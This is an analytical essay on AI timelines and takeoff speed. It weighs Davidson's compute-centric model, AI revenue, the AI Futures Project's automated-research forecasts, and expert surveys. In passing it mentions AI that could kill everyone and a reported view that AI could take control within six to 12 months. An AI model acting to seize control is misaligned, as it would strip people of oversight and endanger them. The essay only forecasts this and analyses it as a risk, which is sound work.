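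The argument about researchers is the easiest to test in the model. Davidson's default exponent is 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.62 times as fast. Kannegieter cites a 2020 study of machine learning by Besiroglu that estimates the exponent at 0.02 to 0.13. At the upper end, adding about 2,060 researchers to a group of ten would only double what the group achieves. With Davidson's best guesses, a much lower exponent moves the most likely date for 100%-AI from 2040 to 2045. Under the heading *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a commenter found that lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 added only two or three years with other settings. The penalty also should not apply fully to AI that helps each researcher work faster, since such AI does not add people who might duplicate one another's work.

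Kannegieter estimated that an invasion of Taiwan would delay AI by about 20 months. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035, so the expected delay was about eight months.

All five arguments are about when AGI arrives. They imply a longer interval only if the delay comes after AI has had large economic effects, and an invasion in 2028 might delay both those effects and AGI.

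### The strongest cases for a faster and a slower takeoff

Davidson also set out the best arguments he could find against his median. A faster takeoff is likely if the comparison with human brains is right and the gap is only about one order of magnitude. Investment could also rise 10- to 100-fold very quickly because it was so low in 2023. A simpler model that treats intelligence as a single scale predicts a takeoff of six months to two years, though it ignores AI's uneven skills.

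The time available to respond to danger could be shorter than takeoff, because AI that gives clear warning signs might come after 20%-AI, and AI that could kill everyone might come before 100%-AI.

The best argument for a slower takeoff is that AI trained on short tasks could earn trillions of dollars without being able to do everything, while training on long tasks might take more than five additional orders of magnitude of compute. Davidson notes that we could then use the compute gap between 20%-AI and AGI to estimate AGI's training requirement, instead of using the requirement to estimate the gap. If 20%-AI takes 10³² FLOP and the remaining tasks require seven orders of magnitude more, AGI takes 10³⁹ FLOP, which makes the second claim false.

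AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, which offers some support for a slow takeoff. Davidson replies that those programs received less investment and could not help with their own development. More importantly, hardly anyone pays beginners to play chess, so the relevant range is between the weakest and strongest people who do a job for a living, which AI may cross much faster. This reply works for a single job, but the interval covers all cognitive tasks, and AI could cross that narrower range in some occupations decades before it does in others.

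### Inputs that later evidence has overtaken

Several of Davidson's inputs already look out of date. The later figures below come mostly from Epoch AI's measurements, and the investment figure comes from the four largest technology companies' plans:

| Input | Davidson's value in 2023 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | doubles every 2.5 years | triples every year |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles about every 3 years at first after wake-up | doubles about every 1.7 years |
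| AI investment | tens of billions of dollars a year | about $725 billion planned for 2026 |
| Largest known training run | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Room for the largest run to use more of the world's chips | 3–4 orders of magnitude | 1.5–2.5 orders of magnitude |

Software makes the most difference to the length of the interval. Davidson knew that most measurements showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumed slower progress for the algorithms needed for AGI. He estimated that a faster rate would make AGI arrive two to five years earlier and speed up takeoff.

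The last row has the opposite effect because less of this one-time growth remains for the period after 20%-AI. The early rise in investment works in the same direction.

Faster software progress can outweigh these limits. With flat training budgets and no automated research, crossing four orders of magnitude takes about 6 years if software keeps tripling every year, and 13.5 years if its growth slows along with that of compute. Davidson's two estimates without automation were 8 and 12 years.

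## Why a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner

A wider effective FLOP gap makes takeoff last longer, but Davidson argues that it also brings AGI sooner, as long as the training requirement for AGI stays the same. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP either way, a wider gap means that 20%-AI needs less training compute. Useful AI then starts helping researchers and attracting investors earlier, so developers reach 10³⁶ FLOP sooner.

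A forecaster can therefore lengthen the interval before AGI by assuming either that 20%-AI is easier to train, which makes the forecast date of AGI earlier, or that AGI is harder to train, which makes it later.

### A toy example

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and AGI requires 10³⁶, nine orders of magnitude more. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until 20%-AI arrives, and by 1.25 a year after that.

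If the gap is two orders of magnitude, training 20%-AI takes 10³⁴ FLOP. Developers reach it after 14 years and AGI 1.6 years later, or 15.6 years in total. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, training 20%-AI takes only 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers reach it after six years and AGI 4.8 years later, or 10.8 years in total. With the larger gap, takeoff lasts three times as long, but AGI arrives almost five years earlier.

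In general,

**years until AGI = (D − G) / s₁ + G / s₂**

Here *D* is the number of orders of magnitude between the current largest run and AGI, *G* is the gap, and *s₁* and *s₂* are the growth rates before and after 20%-AI. Widening the gap by one order of magnitude means that much growth happens in the fast period instead of the slow one. In the example, this lengthens takeoff by 0.8 years but brings AGI forward by 1.2 years, so each extra year of takeoff brings AGI forward by 1.5 years.

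Davidson found the same ratio in the Full Takeoff Model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* reports that shortening takeoff by two years, while holding the difficulty of AGI fixed, delays 100%-AI by about three years. This implies a delay of about five years for 20%-AI. The exact match with the toy example is partly luck, since growth in the full model speeds up gradually instead of jumping once.

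### What the trade-off depends on

The trade-off exists only if 20%-AI speeds up progress. Otherwise, the width of the gap would not affect when AGI arrives. In the toy example, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, so a takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. If progress became only 1.4 times as fast, the delay would be about ten months.

Investors have already weakened the trade-off by spending heavily before AI has had large economic effects. This early spending brings AGI closer regardless of the size of the gap, but it leaves less room for 20%-AI to increase spending further.

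How much a wider gap brings AGI forward also depends on how AI speeds up research. If returns to research are 1, the roughly 16-fold gain in software efficiency from automating most research tasks depends on how many tasks AI has taken over, not how long ago. If the gain came immediately, developers would have all of it by the time they reached AGI, and a wider gap would not bring AGI forward. In practice, extra research takes time to improve software, so an earlier start still helps somewhat. It helps much more if each improvement leads to further acceleration.

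A shortage of money could strengthen the trade-off. If AI developers can keep enlarging their training runs only by earning far more, a wide gap might allow 20%-AI to arrive early enough to bring in the revenue they need. If the gap is narrow, growth in their budgets might slow before 20%-AI arrives, delaying both 20%-AI and AGI by years.

### The comparison with Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors has no effective FLOP gap, because AI in that model does nothing to speed up its own development. A comparison of its dates with those of the Full Takeoff Model therefore gives some idea of how much the feedback matters. These are outputs from 2023:

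| Training requirement (FLOP) | Gap in the Full Takeoff Model | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

Davidson gives the last difference as eight years, but his dates are 12 years apart. The comparison also understates how much earlier his model puts AGI, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which is a lower bar than AGI.

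He attributes about six years of the shift to help from AI systems that fall short of AGI, and about two more to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Other parts of his model make the date somewhat later. When he ran the simulation over the full range of training requirements, the median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors.

Feedback also makes the date less sensitive to how hard AGI is. Raising the training requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays AI by 19 years in Bio Anchors but by only 12 in Davidson's model. The gap widens along with the requirement, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test the trade-off, but it does fit Davidson's remark that the differences between the models are very sensitive to the size of the gap.

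This reasoning made Davidson think AGI by 2060 was more likely than he had before. For AGI not to arrive by then, the world would have to reach 2040 without AI good enough to bring about AGI in the next two decades. He thinks this would probably happen only if the training requirement is high and the gap is narrow. He had previously given more weight to the economists' argument that AI able to do 90% of tasks would be held back by the other 10%. He came to think that such AI would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that AI could soon do the remaining tasks.

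In the model, a narrower gap therefore makes takeoff faster but delays AGI. Setting every input to the value that makes takeoff fastest will not give the earliest possible date for AGI.

### Why an easier AGI comes sooner and faster

Davidson also argues that takeoff will be faster if AGI is easier to develop. An easier AGI arrives earlier too, so in this comparison an early date goes with a fast takeoff. This seems to contradict the trade-off, but the comparison is between worlds where AGI is easy and worlds where it is hard. The toy example can show both patterns, with the same growth rates and starting point:

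| Training requirement (FLOP) | Gap | Years until 20%-AI | Years until AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 2 orders | 4 | 5.6 | 1.6 years |
| 10³⁶ | 2 orders | 14 | 15.6 | 1.6 years |
| 10³⁶ | 4 orders | 10 | 13.2 | 3.2 years |
| 10³⁶ | 6 orders | 6 | 10.8 | 4.8 years |
| 10³⁹ | 6 orders | 12 | 16.8 | 4.8 years |

If the training requirement for AGI is held at 10³⁶ FLOP, a longer takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. The relationship reverses if the gap grows with the requirement, for example from two orders of magnitude at 10³¹ FLOP to four at 10³⁶ and six at 10³⁹. Longer takeoffs then come with later AGI, because AGI is also harder to reach in those cases.

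In Davidson's simulations, lowering the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹ shortens the median takeoff by more than a year and moves the median date for AI that can perform 100% of cognitive tasks from 2043 to 2034.

Whether a slower takeoff goes with earlier or later AGI depends on how much the training requirement rises as the gap widens. In the toy example, raising the requirement by one order of magnitude delays AGI by two years, and widening the gap by one order brings it forward by 1.2 years. Longer takeoffs therefore go with later dates if the requirement rises by more than 0.6 orders for each order the gap widens. In the comparison with Bio Anchors, the requirement rises by six orders while the gap widens by three, a ratio of two, which is well above that threshold.

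### The dispute over what to hold fixed

In his 2018 argument for a slow takeoff, Christiano wrote that the disagreement was mainly about what happens before superintelligent AI. He concluded that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in their 2021 discussion. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further from the present. Those effects are early only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and he objected that this date "is not a fixed point in time" because it depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales.

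In Yudkowsky's version of the graph, AI's impact in a slow takeoff begins to rise shortly before a fast takeoff would have peaked. It then climbs gradually and peaks later.

Davidson partly answers this objection by holding fixed the effective compute that AGI requires and letting the date vary. A slower takeoff then brings forward AGI itself as well as its early effects. But this does not refute Yudkowsky's observation about what people believe. Someone who thinks intelligence comes from a simple method that works extremely well once discovered has a reason to expect both an early AGI and a narrow gap. If they became convinced that the gap was wide, they would probably also conclude that AGI was harder than they had thought.

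Christiano's own expectations fit Yudkowsky's description. A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, suggests that a slow takeoff is hard to imagine mainly for people who cannot picture transformative AI arriving in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. The reply gives the 2030s as the most likely decade and adds that a later date could make takeoff slower, because companies may by then be investing so much that they cannot increase their spending as quickly.

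*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues the opposite about dates. It suggests that the "compute overhang", the computing power that a new AI system could suddenly use, may be smaller now than it will be later. New computing technology, a sudden rise in funding or a temporary ban on large training runs could enlarge it. An AGI built before then would have less spare computing power to use, so takeoff would be slower.

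The overhang in computing power is shrinking for training but growing for running AI. Developers have less and less room to put a larger share of the world's chips into one training run, so a fast takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. Davidson thinks that if AGI could not be trained by about 2035, there would be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems. If AGI took less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there might be too few copies of it to speed up research much. An early AGI could therefore arrive after a short takeoff but take longer to lead to superintelligence.

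### What large effects before AGI would imply

Suppose a forecaster in the toy example expects a gap of two orders of magnitude, so that 20%-AI arrives after 14 years, but it arrives after six. If the forecaster still believes that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap must be six orders of magnitude, and AGI is then 4.8 years away instead of the 9.6 years the forecaster had expected at that point.

The forecaster could instead keep the gap at two orders of magnitude and conclude that AGI takes only 10³² FLOP, which would put it 1.6 years away. Both interpretations bring AGI much closer than the original forecast did, but one gives people three times as long to prepare as the other.

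A third possibility is that AI is doing a fifth of cognitive work using methods that will never do the rest. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating all of them. On this view, large economic effects are weak direct evidence that AGI is near. They could still make AGI arrive sooner if the profits paid for larger training runs or the same systems helped with AI research.

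Yudkowsky would instead take large economic effects as evidence against a sudden takeoff, and perhaps as a sign that AGI had been further away than he thought. In the 2021 discussion, he said that if AI became widespread enough to raise economic growth to 10% a year, this would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, partly because AGI would have had to take long enough to arrive for this to happen.

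These views also differ on what to conclude if AI's effects stay small. If the training requirement is fixed and AI still cannot do 20% of cognitive tasks, Davidson's argument implies that AGI will arrive later but follow the first large effects more quickly. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay on trend until superintelligence arrives, so small effects would not persuade him that AGI was far away. On either view, how much AI speeds up AI research is better evidence of when AGI will arrive than AI's contribution to economic output, which slow adoption can hold down.

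## Three scenarios that each give up one claim

A forecaster who accepts that the three claims conflict has to give up at least one, and each of the three options has defenders. The first claim is false if AGI arrives before AI has had large economic effects. The second is false if AGI takes so much training that AI transforms the economy for decades before AGI arrives. The third is false if AGI follows the large economic effects within about ten years.

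### A sudden takeoff with little economic warning

In the first scenario, AI products keep earning money and helping people with their work, but they add far less than $10 trillion a year to output. Then a research group discovers a much better way for machines to learn, and training the new system takes no more computing power than companies already have. Within a year or two, the system can do nearly everything better than people, and few firms have had time to use the weaker versions.

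Yudkowsky's main evidence for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is human evolution. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same basic parts, yet only people build rockets. Natural selection produced this difference in a few million years without needing ever greater effort for each improvement. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to better mental design do not diminish steeply near the human level. An AI might do even better, because it can be copied, edited and run on faster hardware.

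Christiano answered in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to do science. When our ancestors became slightly better at learning from one another, they gained a lot at once because nothing had pushed them in that direction before. AI developers try to make every model as useful as possible, so they should find such easy gains early. This argument weakens the comparison with human evolution only for abilities that developers know how to improve.

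Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* that the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet discovered. Language models instead learn largely by imitating what people have written. Byrnes guesses that once an AI based on the brain's method does anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence.

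The computing power for this may already exist. Cotra's estimate based on one human lifetime was 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known training run has passed that in effective compute, unless algorithms have improved very slowly since 2020. However, Byrnes's view fits the second claim only loosely. He thinks a modest training run would be enough once someone has the right idea, whereas Davidson's training requirement assumes that more compute could have made up for missing ideas.

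The main difficulty for this scenario is that existing AI keeps becoming more useful. Anyone defending the scenario has to explain why AI's economic impact will stop growing well short of $10 trillion a year, or why AGI will arrive before it reaches that level.

### What AI revenue does to this view

In 2023, Christiano proposed a way to use rising AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. He assumed that in a sudden takeoff, general AI systems would reach yearly revenue of between $10 million and $10 trillion before growth became explosive, with each of the six orders of magnitude in that range equally likely. He expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, which, without explosive growth, would rule out two of the six. A gradual takeoff would have to pass that level anyway, so the odds would shift toward it by a factor of 1.5.

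The same calculation gives a larger shift today. If the highest reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $135 billion. The table shows how far that should move someone who began with even odds, depending on the range they assumed:

| Possible revenue before a sudden takeoff | Shift in odds at $1 billion | Shift in odds at $135 billion | Chance of a sudden takeoff, starting from 50% |
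|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3.2 | 24% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.4 | 29% |
| $60 billion to $10 trillion | none | 1.2 | 46% |

Christiano suggested the second range as a more generous alternative. The third is for someone who thinks tens of billions of dollars should always have been expected. Byrnes pointed out that translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and that tourists were already using crude machine translation in the 1990s. On that view, we can learn little from most of the revenue growth so far.

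Byrnes's more basic objection was that language models are not early versions of AGI. A theory about how AGI will arrive therefore can't be used to predict their revenue, any more than the conservation of energy can be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. He expected language models to level off while they were still mainly assisting skilled people. He thought they could combine known concepts in new ways, but could not keep inventing concepts and correcting their own mistakes for long without their reasoning going wrong.

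Christiano replied that a view about takeoff must include a prediction about these systems. If language models transform the world before AGI exists, takeoff has been gradual, whatever those models are called. Byrnes could accept this and still say that language models will matter about as much as the internet did. Byrnes thought the internet's economic effect might exceed $10 trillion, though Christiano doubted it. If AI had an effect of that size every year, the first claim would hold at the low end of its range, and AGI could still come as a surprise.

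Revenue is therefore moderate evidence against a sudden takeoff in general and weak evidence against Byrnes's version. His prediction that language models will only assist skilled people is easier to test. It seems less likely to be right than it did in 2023, because AI companies now report that their models lead part of their research, though people still supervise the work.

### AGI within about ten years of large effects

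In Davidson's median simulation, AGI arrives about three years after AI becomes able to do a fifth of cognitive work. Governments would see the economy change before AGI arrived, but might have time to pass only one or two major laws.

A simple extrapolation of revenue gives a similar result. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project noted that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, only about 1.6 years after passing $10 trillion. The group gives this method some weight but warns that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

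The AI Futures Project's own forecasts begin with changes inside AI companies. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company that automates its research and soon develops superhuman AI. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, as often happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

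### From an automated coder to superhuman AI

The group's current model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The corresponding milestone in *AI 2027*, the "superhuman coder", was more demanding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it had researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer.

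The model originally dated the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. This left forecasters to guess how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers, and whether the trend would bend upwards. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. It gives most weight to the speed-up, *u*, and in its simplest version assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a constant rate:

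**months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(u at automated coder − 1) / (u now − 1)]**

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The first row below uses his values, and the others change one of them:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months until automated coder | Date |
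|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4× | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in a study that METR thinks understated the benefit, and the 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Even this difference changes the date by less than two years, because the speed-up is assumed to grow exponentially. The assumption that this growth continues matters more. If the last few coding tasks are much harder to automate, the speed-up could level off before it reaches 20.

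An automated coder can run experiments quickly, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The second stage automates this "research taste", which includes choosing research directions and learning from results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher that can replace all the company's human researchers. How long this takes depends on how good AI already is at research taste when coding is automated, and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, but much of what researchers have to judge has no such answer.

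In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The model ends at superintelligence, but it also tracks when AI becomes at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than AGI as defined here, which only has to match a human professional. The model's estimates of general abilities are also very rough, because it mainly simulates AI research.

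The third stage accelerates if AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. The AI Futures Project summarises this balance as *b*, the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the previous one, assuming that only research taste improves. If *b* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

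In the model behind *AI 2027*, *b* was about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months. The December 2025 model has a median *b* of 1.2, and at that value the same five doublings would take almost four years. About 38% of its simulations still had *b* below 1, and 17% were at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model. In the full model, growing computing power and better coding shorten these times.

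### How the forecasts have moved

The group's forecasts have changed several times, for different reasons:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
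| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. The earlier version wrongly assumed that software research does not get harder as it advances, left out the computing power that experiments need, and had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI speeds up research. These corrections, together with slower expected growth in computing power and staff, made the model's median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay.

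By August 2026, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from 65% in an earlier assessment. A Second Thoughts discussion objects that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The August assessment dropped some older benchmark and computing predictions, but the speed-up of research still lagged far behind the other measures. A reply, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, says that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up research.

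New evidence on that point arrived in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this below 4%.

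All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of several trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026.

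These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At 1.3-fold, with AI responsible for the same share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The model also gave the result less than a 4% chance, so filtering its simulations may not be enough to fix it, and the group says its analysis of what went wrong is highly preliminary.

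Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take control within six to 12 months. If that report is right, the best-known defender of a slow takeoff expects the decisive events while AI revenue is still in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

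In that case, the first claim would probably be the false one. If the two leading companies' revenue grew sixfold in a year, it would reach only about $800 billion by late 2027. AI would then add $10 trillion a year only if customers gained more than $12 for every dollar they spent. AGI in 2027 would therefore probably come before the large economic effects, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, although it would still come from language models and very large investments.

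### The 1.5-year figure

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulations to slow AI development. To show how a limit on risk might work, it describes hypothetical assessors who conclude that 1.5 years separate an automated coder from AI that outperforms top experts. The proposal gives this figure "for the sake of example" and adds that the group is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Some writers nevertheless attribute to the group an estimate that takeoff would last 1.5 years at full speed.

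*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) repeats the figure as the group's estimate and builds an economic model around it. In the model, computing power grows eightfold over the 18 months, and AI makes research ten times as fast by the end. The results may be useful for comparing regulations, but they are not evidence that takeoff would last 18 months.

The group's actual forecasts are less definite. In December 2025, Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following an automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after further training, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. None of these periods is directly comparable to Davidson's, because a company could automate its coding while AI was still far from doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

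### Decades of growth while AGI remains far away

In the third scenario, AI gradually takes over office work, driving, customer service and much else. The world economy grows several times as fast as usual, and people move to the tasks AI cannot do. Automating each new group of tasks requires more computing power, better data and often a new method, so people still have useful work decades later.

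Erdil made the best-known argument for long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. One reason for his 20-year median is that tests measure what AI does easily, while an ordinary job requires pursuing a goal for months, noticing what has changed and coping with situations that nobody described in advance. Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, so he expected AI progress to slow once companies could no longer increase their spending so quickly.

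Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, also from 2025, that researchers' work is harder to automate than it looks. It requires so many different skills that AI able to do all of it could probably do most other jobs. AI would therefore spread through the economy before it replaced researchers. The AI Futures Project instead expects AI to take over research at a few companies while most other work has barely changed.

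Growth can be fast even if AGI is distant, because automating part of the economy is already worth a great deal. Suppose AI does 20% of cognitive tasks and each year takes over a tenth of those that people still do. AI would reach 95% in about 26 years. By the formula for partial automation, labour would become at least 11% more productive every year. If companies built enough machines and buildings to keep up, output would grow about as quickly, and after those 26 years the economy would be at least 16 times as large as without this automation. AI would still be unable to do one cognitive task in 20.

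It is hard to explain why automation would continue so slowly. An economy growing at 11% a year could increase training budgets at the same rate. If chips kept improving at their recent pace and software progress slowed along with compute growth, effective compute would grow by nearly ten orders of magnitude in 26 years. Automated research could add about one more. Since 20%-AI presumably needs more training than current models have had, training AGI would have to take at least 10³⁸ FLOP by the slowest estimate of recent algorithmic progress, and about 10⁴⁰ by the fastest. Both figures meet the rough definition of "extremely large", so the second claim would be false.

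Such a requirement is possible, as it falls below Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. But the scenario also depends on AI research remaining hard to automate, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against that. A defender could reply that AI has sped up one company's research while its computing power was growing quickly, and that progress will slow when that growth does. This reply would be much less convincing if the acceleration continued after computing power growth had slowed.

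### Where surveys and prediction platforms fall

Surveys give dates for AGI that fit all three scenarios. For its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median answer was 80%. Assuming this happens by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

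Because the forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, an expert who gives that an 80% chance, and thinks AGI would then be equally likely to come before or after 2050, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate for Anthropic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

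Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires AI to pass harder tests and to have robotic skills, such as assembling a model car. Neither question requires AI to do every professional's job.

The institute's definition is much more demanding. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one unusually difficult occupation could delay AGI for years. Part of the 18-year difference between its panel's median and the later Metaculus date must come from the differing definitions, but we can't tell how much because nobody asked both groups the same question.

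An earlier survey of AI researchers shows how large the effect can be. In 2023, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines able to fully automate every occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that the first date had moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey and the second 48 years earlier, and that a question's framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. They also find that people with similar training often disagree widely even when they use the same data and definition.

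People who give similar dates for AGI can also disagree about what it would do to the world. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a Planned Obsolescence post, Ajeya Cotra asks readers to imagine that AI can do all scientists' intellectual work by 2028. Some people expect centuries of technological progress within months after that. Others expect that AI would first need new factories and robots, but would still transform the world within years. Many who worry less about AI expect research to speed up only slightly. Cotra suspects that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder version of AGI in mind, which makes the later stages of takeoff look longer.

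A survey date for AGI cannot show which of the three claims someone rejects. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 might expect large economic effects in 2030, which would make the interval 20 years, or in 2045, which would make it five. Forecasters would have to give both dates. The table therefore includes only views that say something about the order of events:

| View | Claim it denies | Reason |
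|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: sudden takeoff | First | AI becomes superhuman before weaker systems have much effect on output |
| Byrnes: brain-like AGI | First, unless language models have large effects on their own | AGI needs a new learning method, and little further work once someone finds it |
| Davidson: AGI soon after large effects | Third | Investment and automated research carry AI across the remaining gap in years |
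| Lifland and colleagues: automated research in 2027 | Third, and probably the first | AI takes over AI research before most of the economy has adopted it |
| Erdil: broad automation over decades | Second | The hardest tasks need far more compute, and automated researchers cannot make up for it |
| Cotra's sceptics: early AGI, slow change | First | Even AI that can do scientists' work changes the economy slowly |

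## How all three claims could still be true

The three claims conflict only if AI's large economic effects bring AGI closer by funding larger training runs and speeding up research. If something else determines when AGI arrives, AI could transform the economy while AGI stayed decades away, even if training AGI took only a modest amount of compute.

A bust in AI investment or a chip shortage could also delay AGI, but investors have strong reasons to end either one while AI adds trillions of dollars a year. Money helps less if AGI depends on a method that nobody has found, if AI can learn some jobs only from years of real-world experience, or if governments hold development back. For the third claim to be true, one of these obstacles, or several in a row, would have to last about 20 years after AI began to have large effects.

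### A method that nobody has found

An old result about neural networks shows how a missing method differs from a shortage of compute. The simplest kind of network, which connects its inputs directly to its output, cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. No setting of its connections gives the right answer in every case, so more training doesn't help. With two extra units between the inputs and the output, a network can learn the task using almost no compute.

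No number of chips has the same effect as those two extra units. Davidson's framework therefore doesn't cover a missing method of this kind, because in that framework better algorithms only reduce the compute needed.

If AGI needs such a method, all three claims can be true only if the second means that AGI will take a modest training run once someone has found the right method. That is a natural reading, but Davidson's model measures something different.

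Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that AGI needs a new approach. He argues that language models learn from text, which leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. He also argues that a system that produces one word after another plans badly because it does not work out the consequences of an action before choosing it. He wants AI to learn a model of the world, largely from video, and use it to plan.

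The comparison with a child is weaker than it looks. People who are blind from birth become lawyers and programmers without that visual data, and developers already train models on images and video. LeCun's point about planning is harder to dismiss, although reasoning models can now complete software tasks that take people hours. Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, makes the related objection that language models stop learning when training ends, whereas people keep learning from the results of what they do.

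Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the opposite. He points to more than a decade of evidence that AI's general abilities improve predictably with computing power, though that evidence covers only the abilities that developers measure. He thinks another year or two of this improvement would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Even if LeCun is right, a weaker version of Davidson's argument still applies. Large economic effects would fund more people to look for the missing method, and AI could help them. Chan and colleagues write that automated research could produce new paradigms, and they report that AI is already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal.

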